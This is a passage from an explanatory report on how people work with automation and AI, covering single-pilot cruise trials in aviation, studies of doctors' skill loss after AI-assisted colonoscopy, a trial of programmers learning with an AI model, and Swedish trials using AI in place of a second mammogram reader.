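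The second scenario was a double hydraulic failure over the Atlantic. One system failed while the pilot was alone, and the other as the captain got back to his seat. The lone pilots' median rating of mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. It fell only to 6.8 once the captain was allowed to help. Three of the nine decided where to divert before the captain was back, as three had in the medical scenario. In each scenario the crew later changed one of those three decisions, though the change in the hydraulic case was to a longer runway with better weather and not a correction of an obvious mistake. (The summary of the study counts eight lone decisions and four changes, perhaps because it includes decisions made during the captain's 15-minute wait.)

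In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule by operating equipment or joining in the decision. Pilots called the rule artificial, especially for a captain, who is responsible for the flight. But these captains had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar and had not been asleep, so they had less reason to wait than a groggy captain would. The result may therefore exaggerate how often crews would break the rule. However, a groggy captain may not realise that he is impaired.

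The experiment also had no runs in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout, so it can't show that an ordinary crew would have avoided the Lisbon mistake. Nor does it show how often lone pilots would make that mistake. Rutten and colleagues present their results as a guide to possible hazards, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

### Sleep and fatigue

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) ran the second experiment with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator and reported it in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. This time the first officers slept and the captains flew. Two crews completed a full segment of two and a half hours. For the other three, the researchers interrupted the rest after 67 minutes by simulating the closure of the destination airport, then simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

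The final report says that 80 percent of crews, meaning four of five captains, reported high fatigue during the single-pilot segment. The pilots had arrived at three in the morning after sleeping 3.6 hours on average, and were not allowed caffeine or food during the flight. Fatigue and boredom were higher during the segment than before or after it. But the experiment had no comparison crew that kept both pilots awake, so it can't separate the effect of being alone from the effect of too little sleep.

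The first officers who completed the full segment slept for 99 of the 130 minutes available, so the rest period was of some use. Those woken early had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began. Their crews discharged the first extinguisher after an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0 minutes for crews whose resting pilot had long been awake. This suggests that crews can carry out a practised emergency drill despite sleep inertia. However, one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs and check his own work.

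Five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia does no harm. The two woken pilots with usable sleep recordings woke from the lightest stage of sleep, which probably made their task easier. Earlier research suggests that impairment after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Choosing an airport in bad weather also takes more thought than a memorised drill.

### Why equal safety could not be shown

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. Cross-checking was one of the main gaps. A computer could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who questions the full range of a pilot's decisions. A pilot alone would often have to check his own work, and might repeat the mistaken assumption that caused the error.

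Monitoring the pilot was another gap, because no available instrument could recognise every kind of incapacitation. Sensors were also less accurate than a colleague, who can notice an odd remark or a change in skin colour and ask about it. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but might miss subtle impairment, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. A system that checks for illogical control inputs would have little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods.

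At 35,000 feet, a sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves people about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for the whole segment, which is slightly longer than healthy pilots go between toilet visits on average.

This finding does not show that eMCO is dangerous. The researchers could not test the manufacturers' planned equipment because the manufacturers had not provided details of several of the systems. EASA says the conclusion takes today's cockpits as its reference. But a company that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, and describing future equipment does not show that.

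### The manufacturers' case

Many aircraft makers and suppliers have an interest in smaller crews. According to the review *Single-pilot airline operations*, most major manufacturers were developing single-pilot aircraft. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues argue that reduced crews could lower operating costs while maintaining safety. Matessa worked for Rockwell Collins, which makes cockpit equipment.

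Their case for eMCO is better than their case for removing the second pilot altogether. In cruise there is usually more time to deal with a problem than near the ground, and the second pilot is still on board. Regulators already accept controlled rest, which leaves one pilot alone with a sleeping colleague, and eMCO extends that practice. Two pilots on duty may not both be alert, and many pilots in the project's survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. Two hours of planned sleep might leave one of them fresher for the landing. Pilots are also an imperfect safeguard. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues note that accident statistics list the crew as a causal factor in more than 60 percent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft.

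A computer that draws on different data might also miss different errors than the pilot does, which would make ρ in the formula lower than for two people reading the same display. Several pilots in the A350 study asked for a system that would recommend a diversion airport based on the weather and the aircraft's landing performance. Such a system could have warned the first officer about Lisbon.

But if the pilot simply followed the computer's recommendation, the computer would no longer be a second check. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions they received, even with accurate gauges in front of them. It would be safer for the pilot to choose an airport first and the computer to compare that choice with its own. The computer would still need reliable data. Rutten and colleagues give the example of false satellite positions, which may set off no alarm, so an alert pilot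 has to notice them.

Airlines would save most if rest during eMCO allowed two pilots to fly routes that now require three, but Rutten and colleagues assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. They therefore expected airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training without the main saving. Relaxing the limits would bring that saving, but a crew that needed the rest to complete the flight legally might then have to divert if it was interrupted. This would give the lone pilot a strong reason not to wake the other.

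### The pilots' case

Pilots' unions object to eMCO as well as to single-pilot flights. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) presents two pilots on the flight deck as key to safe and secure air travel. The union's best evidence is a simulator experiment by NASA and the FAA, published in 2017, in which 36 pilots flew a Boeing 737 in a crew of two, in a reduced crew or alone. By Freeze's account, pilots flying alone had much more work when something went wrong, and errors increased with workload. They could still deal with the problems, but rated both workload and safety in an emergency as unacceptable.

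Help from the ground does not fully solve this. Freeze cites a NASA analysis in which a pilot with ground support had up to 24 percent more tasks than a captain in a normal crew during an event such as a diversion. A ground pilot responsible for several aircraft could also be busy with another one. These are stronger objections to flying a whole route alone than to eMCO, where the second pilot can return. The central questions for eMCO are whether the pilot flying calls the second pilot early enough and how soon the second pilot can think clearly.

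The unions also point to emergencies that crews survived. Freeze describes an Air Transat A330 that lost both engines over the Atlantic in 2001 after a fuel leak. Its two pilots glided it to a runway in the Azores. The story doesn't show how one pilot would have fared in the same aircraft. It was also selected for its outcome, as the NTSB's accidents were.

Unions want to protect jobs, manufacturers want to sell aircraft and airlines want to save on wages. These interests don't make their evidence wrong, but they do explain why the research became so sensitive. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among those consulted, along with the airlines' trade body and international pilots' associations. As public attention grew, EASA asked the project to stop promoting its website and decided that the project should not take part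 in public events. The project also dropped its plan for a LinkedIn account.

### Where regulation stands

Two pilots remain the rule in Europe and the United States. ALPA notes that US regulations require at least two pilots in the cockpit of large passenger and cargo aircraft. After the European findings, Dubois wrote in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Dragonfly, Airbus's advanced automation project, might stay at the research stage for some years.

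EASA has not ruled out smaller crews permanently. In its 2025 safety plan, it turned to a "smart cockpit" for two-pilot flights, with equipment that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness and performance. EASA will consider new arrangements only if the technology improves safety on those flights, and it gives no date. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), a paper from the British aerospace institute ATI, had argued that work on single-pilot cockpits would produce useful technology however many pilots were on board.

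EASA's order of work lets airlines record, while two pilots are still flying, which errors the equipment catches, which ones the second pilot catches and which ones both miss. Before deciding whether the equipment can take over any of the second pilot's work, a regulator could use those records to estimate how often the equipment and the pilots miss the same errors.

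## Losing skill to AI: colonoscopy in Poland and programmers in training

Casner and colleagues could not say how much skill their 747 pilots had lost, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier. Colonoscopy offers a better chance to measure skill loss. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI systems now analyse the camera's picture during the examination and mark possible growths.

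### Detection before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. After the AI arrived, a trial at the centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before and three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system.

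Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4 percent. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. (The "after" figures here come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its totals.)

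| Unaided detection rate | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate as before, 0.063 per examination compared with 0.062. They found six cancers before and eight after. This is somewhat reassuring, but these growths are rare, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a rise or fall of about half.

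### What else changed in those months

A before-and-after comparison can attribute to the AI the effects of other changes made at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed appointments, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or they may have seen these patients instead of screening patients. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

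The patients from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. The patients seen later were a little younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, but age cannot explain much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points for age alone to explain the whole fall. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 40 percent after.

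The date determined whether doctors examined a patient with AI. This makes it fair to compare AI days with other days in the same months, but it does not make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones. On AI days the detection rate was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Both later rates, with and without AI, could be low because the doctors had become less careful and the AI only partly made up for it, or because the later patients had fewer adenomas. Data from similar centres without AI would have helped to separate these explanations, since a change in patients should have lowered detection there too.

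Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If the women's rate had held steady, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Regression to the mean could explain why the fall was so concentrated. It explains the overall fall less well, because rates at the centres that started low should then have risen, and they fell slightly.

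If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for its mark. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, because they had decades of experience, had used the AI for about three months and still did 47 percent of their examinations without it. The researchers similarly suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The effect would then be automation complacency that carried over to examinations without AI, and it might disappear soon after doctors stopped using the AI altogether.

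### Critics and other studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, accept its result but are not alarmed by it. They call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure those other parts, so it can't show whether patients benefited from the shift. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about serrated lesions, a kind of growth that the study left out of its detection rate and that AI may not help doctors find.

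In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect could be larger for serrated lesions. They call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

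Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and followed doctors for longer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

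| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI use had ended, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. The Polish effect could therefore be real but temporary.

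The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling either. The Polish doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas, so many of the growths they missed may have been too small to count in the Norwegian measure. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may have used it too little to come to depend on it. The confidence interval for this group still includes a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

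A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. But Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of examinations without AI and only 0.7 percent with it. They suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these rates represented 31 and 16 cancers, that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. The reply is more convincing than the objection, because a distracting box is unlikely to make a doctor miss a growth that large. However, the study's finding about skill is also open to another explanation, since its doctors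 gained three years of experience that could have offset any loss from using AI.

### Never learning the skill

An experienced doctor who has grown careless may recover quickly, but someone who learned the job with AI may have no earlier skill to recover. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because the machine did the task during training. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, calls it "upskilling inhibition" and argues that trainees build judgement by working through hard cases, and that AI may take those cases away.

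The evidence from colonoscopy does not support this fear so far. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In Norway, the less experienced doctors were no worse after using AI. A detection system leaves the trainee to handle the instrument and judge each growth, so it takes over less of the work than an AI that can do the whole task.

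*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of on-the-job learning, run for the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had no AI. Everyone was told to work fast and had up to 35 minutes. They then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

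The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, against 67 percent for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on finding errors, the skill that a person checking AI-written code needs most. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from fixing them unaided. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

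How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
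| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69 percent, about as much as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. However, the trial did not assign people to these patterns, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and might have scored well whatever they did. The trial shows that giving people this assistant reduced what they learned, but it did not test whether telling them to ask better questions would fix that.

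The study also tested what people learned in 35 minutes or less, with the quiz straight afterwards. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They were experienced people failing to learn one new tool. A beginner who uses AI throughout training could lose much more, or could learn in other ways. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that do a task without being asked step by step, because some participants seemed to learn while working out what to ask.

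Two other studies also suggest that relying on AI can harm skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used AI help more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI-era practice habits improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests. In both studies people chose how much AI to use, so weaker learners may have relied on it more.

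### Aviation's rules for doctors

Doctors at several eye hospitals and universities joined three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department to propose remedies based on aviation. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, recommend that hospitals:

- measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice
- teach trainees the basic skills before giving them AI
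- define what clinicians must know about AI, including how it fails
- run simulations in which the AI fails, and take it away without notice from time to time
- teach clinicians enough about each system to know when to stop using it

Unaided practice has the clearest model in aviation, but Ong and colleagues go further by suggesting "manual proficiency quotas", which the FAA advises against setting without scientific evidence. They also call the loss of skill through automation "predictable and reversible", although the studies of pilots have not established a timetable for it. No trial has compared doctors who have a quota with doctors who don't. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, more than any likely quota would require, and their unaided detection still fell. The AI may not have caused the fall, but if it did, regular unaided work did not prevent it. If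 the cause was a habit of waiting for the AI's mark, doctors may also need a reason to search actively when they use AI.

A quota would also need enforcing. In two early pilot studies for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 percent and then about 25 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers gave stricter warnings. The Polish centres avoided this problem by switching the system off automatically.

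Measuring how clinicians perform without AI is easier to justify, because a hospital can't otherwise detect a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about workplaces in general, arguing that records of AI use show what people produce with it but not whether they are learning. Ong and colleagues give the example of Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade the images. Such tests work well for images because everyone can grade the same set with known answers.

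Skill at colonoscopy is harder to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in a single doctor, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations from before the doctor started using AI and 800 from after. With 100 of each, chance alone could produce a 12-point difference in the detection rate. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from a few months of detection rates whether one doctor's skill had slipped, but it could monitor a whole department or test doctors on recorded videos.

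An unannounced break from the AI tests whether a doctor can still find growths alone, since the doctor can see that the AI is off. A simulated failure, in which the AI stays on but misses a growth, tests whether the doctor catches the miss without that cue. Skitka found no remedy for omission errors, which happen in this second situation, but her training did reduce commission errors. That gives some support for teaching people to question wrong advice, although practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the 747 pilots with hidden faults.

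Ong and colleagues cite no trial in which simulated AI failures made clinicians safer. Their nearest medical example is the drill some eye surgeons run for a rare complication of cataract surgery, but hospitals organise these drills irregularly. For unannounced failures, they cite a 2024 paper on "reliance drills", which Hunter and colleagues present as a way to monitor dependence on AI. Detecting dependence is useful but does not by itself reduce it. Secretly making the AI fail during a real patient's care would also be hard to defend, so hospitals would have to use recordings or a simulator.

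Of the other recommendations, teaching skills before AI has the best evidence. It comes from Shen and Tamkin's trial and from a 2025 experiment, cited by Ong and colleagues, in which people learned less deeply from AI chatbots than from web searches. The results from Orzeszko's trainees are a reason not to apply this recommendation to every kind of AI. The case for AI literacy is mainly common sense so far. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how a system reaches its results can backfire, because a detailed explanation may make people trust a wrong answer. They would judge an explanation by whether it helps the clinician decide when to rely on the system. This follows the pilots' rule of reducing automation when they no longer understand it. But a pilot can usually fly by hand at once, while a doctor may have no quick way to replace an AI's risk score.

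### The case for letting the skill go

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills. But medicine has given up skills before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to for many complications, because the newer methods can deal with them. If AI becomes dependable and is always available, doctors could make better use of the time they now put into keeping up unaided skills.

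Automatic landing supports this view less than it seems to. KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026) describes a doctor whose aircraft had landed itself in near-zero visibility, and who wondered when the trickiest diagnoses would work the same way. It notes that automatic landing has a narrow, well-defined purpose. Ong and colleagues add that it has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it. Generative AI has no comparable limits, so a doctor can't tell in advance which cases are safe to leave to it. The change Chehade describes also took 15 to 20 years, during which some patients presumably still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way.

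Unaided practice has a cost if AI finds growths that doctors miss. Suppose doctors do a share u of their examinations without AI for practice, and the AI would have added b points to the detection rate in those. Suppose also that the AI is unavailable for a share q of examinations, and that practice preserves s points of detection in those. As a preparation for outages, practice is worth its cost roughly when

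q × s > u × b

In the Polish study, AI raised the detection rate by about 3 points when it was on, and practice might prevent a 6-point fall in the rate without it. If doctors did one examination in ten unaided to keep up their skill, they would detect more overall only if the AI were unavailable for more than 5 percent of examinations. Few hospitals would keep a system that unreliable, so outages alone are a weak reason to set a quota of unaided examinations.

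The stronger reason is that practice might keep doctors searching carefully while the AI is on. In the same example, a gain of about a third of a percentage point on every AI-assisted examination would make up for the loss. Nobody has measured whether practice produces such a gain, but the Polish figures show why it would matter. If the fall was real, doctors with AI (25.3 percent) did no better than they had before without it (28.4 percent), and they still needed to pay attention themselves even when using a dependable machine. After adjustment, however, the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant.

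The harm to patients from unaided practice would also vary. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more with AI than without it, so practising without it would probably do their patients little harm. The share of examinations in which the less experienced doctors found polyps was nearly 8 percentage points higher with AI. In another randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI did not significantly raise the overall detection rate, but it helped junior doctors and raised detection by 7.9 points in patients whose stool test had been positive. Teaching doctors to work unaided before giving them AI would therefore withhold it where it seems to help most.

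How much those patients would lose is uncertain. Most of the extra adenomas in that trial were tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths, and that using it leads doctors to remove more harmless growths. Budzyń and his co-authors add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if the doctors working without it had already become less careful from using it before.

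On this evidence, hospitals could reasonably schedule days when experienced doctors work without AI, since patients lose little on those days and the hospital can see whether detection is slipping. Trainees could mark what they see in recorded examinations before the AI's marks appear, so that they practise searching unaided without withholding the AI from a patient.

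## AI in place of the second reader: breast screening in Sweden

European breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which makes screening closely comparable to a two-pilot crew. AI can therefore take the place of a colleague, whereas in the colonoscopy studies it assisted a doctor who would otherwise have searched alone. Researchers in Sweden have tested having AI do much of the second reader's work.

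### How double reading works

Each radiologist examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German system, in which two radiologists read the images independently and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the case. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist could refer a difficult scan to a meeting, where two radiologists looked at it again and decided together.

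Unlike two pilots, who divide the work, two readers do the same job separately. If neither knows the other's opinion, they should miss fewer of the same things than two pilots who share the same distractions. They still miss some of the same cancers because both look at the same images. In German data from 2011 to 2016, cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, screening found only about 70 percent of cancers despite double reading.

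The work is also repetitive. Radiologists in such programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries have too few radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

### How the AI sorted the scans

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 percent that scored 10.

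Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks until the radiologists turned them on, which they were told to do only at the end of their reading. They therefore searched before seeing the AI's marks, much as a pilot might choose a diversion airport before looking at the computer's choice.

The AI also flagged roughly the riskiest 1 percent of scans. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women with these scans unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of them, so they evidently did not just follow the AI's flags.

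### Cancers, false alarms and workload

The table combines Hernström's results with interval cancer figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which had a longer follow-up. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
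|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

Screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

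Interval cancers were the trial's main measure because some are cancers that the readers missed. The researchers wanted to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met that standard. It is compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The AI group had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those differences only descriptively.

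They also report that sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Two random groups of this size should have started with similar numbers of cancers, so apart from chance, the likely explanation is that many of the additional cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women more severe disease, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The slowest-growing kind of early cancer did not become more common in the AI group, which makes overtreatment less of a worry.

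### How much of the second reader the AI replaced

In MASAI, a second radiologist read only the scans most likely to show cancer. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study that included the version of Transpara used in MASAI, 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening were in scans with a score of 10. If the share was similar in Sweden, screening found cancer in about one in 13 of the scans read by two radiologists and about one in 1,100 of those read by one.

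The trial is therefore good evidence for reserving the second reader for the riskiest scans. It is weaker evidence that one person with AI can match two people on a hard case, because two people probably still read most of the hard cases, along with the AI. The arrangement looks a little like single-pilot cruise (eMCO), but the AI sorted the scans by what was in them, while an airline can't know in advance which flights will have an emergency during cruise.

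The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm tested replacement more directly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Neither arrangement was significantly worse than two radiologists. Radiologists still took part in both, because scans that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference.

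At those conferences, radiologists took a colleague's suspicion more seriously than the AI's. DOTmed reports that they recalled 4.6 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, 14.2 percent of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 57.2 percent of those whom both radiologists had flagged. It adds that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate, so the radiologists may have dismissed some of its warnings too readily, as a captain may dismiss a junior pilot's.

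### What the trial leaves open

MASAI did not test whether radiologists lose skill. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they regularly worked without AI. Radiologists at a hospital that adopted the system permanently would not get that practice. The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to keep checking unaided performance, although they don't show that radiologists would have the same problem.

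Radiologists' trust in the AI may also have changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the AI group's detection rate was 1.2 times the control group's among the first 80,033 women, and 1.29 times in the final results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and perhaps came to trust it more, which could in time make them check less.

The trial could also have missed rare failures. The software failed to process 342 scans, which then had ordinary double reading. Such failures are easy to notice, but a silent fault, such as wrong scores after a software update, could affect thousands of scans before anyone saw a pattern. A fault that struck one scan in 100,000 at random would have had about a 59 percent chance of never occurring among the 53,043 women in the AI group.

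An AI system can also repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas radiologists differ in what they overlook. In a possible example from MASAI, screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, in the AI group and 40 in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that the AI gave lobular cancers lower scores, but clinics should monitor this kind of pattern.

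These results came from one country, one make of X-ray machine, one AI product and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' screening experience. Results elsewhere are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark, with fewer false alarms, and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany, with about the same recall rate. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random, so other differences may have contributed. New versions also need their own tests. In the Norwegian study, a later version of Transpara gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, but to no more of the interval cancers.

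### When the AI is wrong

MASAI shows how radiologists and AI performed together on average. Several experiments look separately at cases in which the AI was wrong.

The best-known early study is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system was suggesting a category on the standard scale of suspicion for mammograms. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The comparison may exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the scans that came with them may have been harder to rate.

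Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided that problem by having ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 scans twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

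Readers did better when the AI marked a spot on a healthy breast, correctly clearing 39 percent of the scans, compared with 21 percent without AI. This increase and the drop in detection both mean fewer recalls, so part of the drop could come from readers becoming more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, and not only from the missing marks. Eye tracking showed 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers, compared with 0.47 without AI, a small change next to the near-halving of detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

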